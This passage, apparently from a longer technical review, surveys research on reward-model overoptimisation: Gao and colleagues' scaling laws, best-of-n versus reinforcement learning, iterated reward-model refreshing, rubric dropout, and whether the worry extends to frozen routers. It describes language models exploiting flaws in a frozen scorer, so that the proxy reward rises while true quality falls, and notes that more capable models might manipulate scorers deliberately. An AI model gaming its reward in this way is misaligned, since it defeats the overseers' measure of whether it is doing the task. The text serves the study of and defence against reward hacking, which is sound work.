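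Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when either process optimises too hard against a frozen reward model. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and used 90% of them to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers for a frozen proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

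The gold score first rose and then fell. They measured how far the answers had moved from the original model by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that these curves fit the gold score $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. Setting the derivatives to zero gives peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so their peaks came later and were higher. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

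They trace the two coefficients to different errors in the proxy. If the proxy is the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in true value. This error reduces $\alpha$, but it can't make the true value fall. The fall in true value, and hence most of $\beta$, comes from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, where its scores are no longer reliable. The worked example has this second kind of error.

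Best-of-$n$ sampling never changes the language model, so all of the over-optimisation happens in the selection, whereas in reinforcement learning it happens inside the model. At the same proxy score, the two methods gave broadly similar gold scores, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Relocating the optimisation into the model therefore did not make each unit of proxy score more harmful in this setting.

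Training can, however, exploit flaws in the scorer that best-of-$n$ sampling would rarely find. Best-of-$n$ sampling only selects among answers that the original model gives. If a flawed answer with a very high score has a probability of one in a million, 1,000 samples will contain it about 0.1% of the time. Reinforcement learning could raise that probability step by step if answers along the way also score well. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows in a small exact example that the location of a scorer's flaw changes which behaviour each method favours. Distance from the original model is therefore not enough to rank the methods by risk.

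Overoptimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preference data. The formula used for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods' win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

### Refreshing the score

If a frozen score causes the problem, updating it should help. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict by how much. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, with a new reward model every time and unchanged coefficients, the final gold score is

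$$d\left(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k\right).$$

The gain from refreshing is $\beta d\log k$, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. Refreshing does not correct the errors that reduce $\alpha$.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a language model of 410 million parameters, using a larger reward model instead of people to supply the preferences. In each round they collected preferences on the latest model's answers, trained a new reward model and optimised against it. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank, but the gains levelled off after three rounds and some over-optimisation remained after four. Training each new reward model on the preferences from all rounds worked best.

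Restarting from the original language model in every round was the most reliable option. When they continued from the latest version instead, the model did not recover from earlier over-optimisation, and its average gold score never exceeded zero in the third and fourth rounds. Gao and colleagues' prediction assumes this kind of continued training, so the gains it predicts may not appear if an early round over-optimises.

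In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues found similar over-optimisation in a newer training method, where a language-model judge checks each answer against a written list of criteria and the reward is the share it marks as satisfied. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions and had a stronger judge grade its answers on a separate benchmark. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in multimodal models, too, rewards rose while an independent score fell.

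Yang and colleagues' remedy leaves the judge frozen but drops a random part of the criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion earns a reward every time. The figures are the stronger judge's scores for Qwen3-8B:

| | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
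| About 50% dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did not prevent it. On science questions, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have worked better than continuing the dropout run, but finding the peak requires the stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much per token.

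### How far the worry extends

The reward-model results are a good reason to worry about relocation wherever components train on a selector's score. A frozen score does not change while the components learn to exploit it, and Wolf and colleagues' experiments suggest that the damage can be hard to undo. The problem may also grow as models become more capable. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the scorer deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail for models that can. However, language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters showed nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores, so size alone did not increase exploitation in that comparison.

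The case is much weaker for frozen routers. In these experiments the reward model's score replaced the external objective, whereas experts under a frozen router usually train on the language loss. The layers below may steer the router, but they are trained to improve predictions rather than to obtain high scores. Load-balancing losses are the main exception, and their one example of relocation came with better results.

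Developers could still favour high-scoring components without gradients, by keeping those that a frozen selector chose most often and replacing the others. This would be true even if each component had trained only on the external objective.

To test this directly for routers, researchers could train four versions of one model with a frozen router, with and without a stop-gradient on the router's input and with and without a balancing loss. They could then compare the chosen experts with alternatives on the same tokens, as Yoon and colleagues did for learned routers. If relocation is harmful, selection regret should be highest when gradients from the balancing loss can reach the layers below the router. Researchers would have to record the routes themselves, because two different routes can give identical token probabilities, as Jin and colleagues point out.
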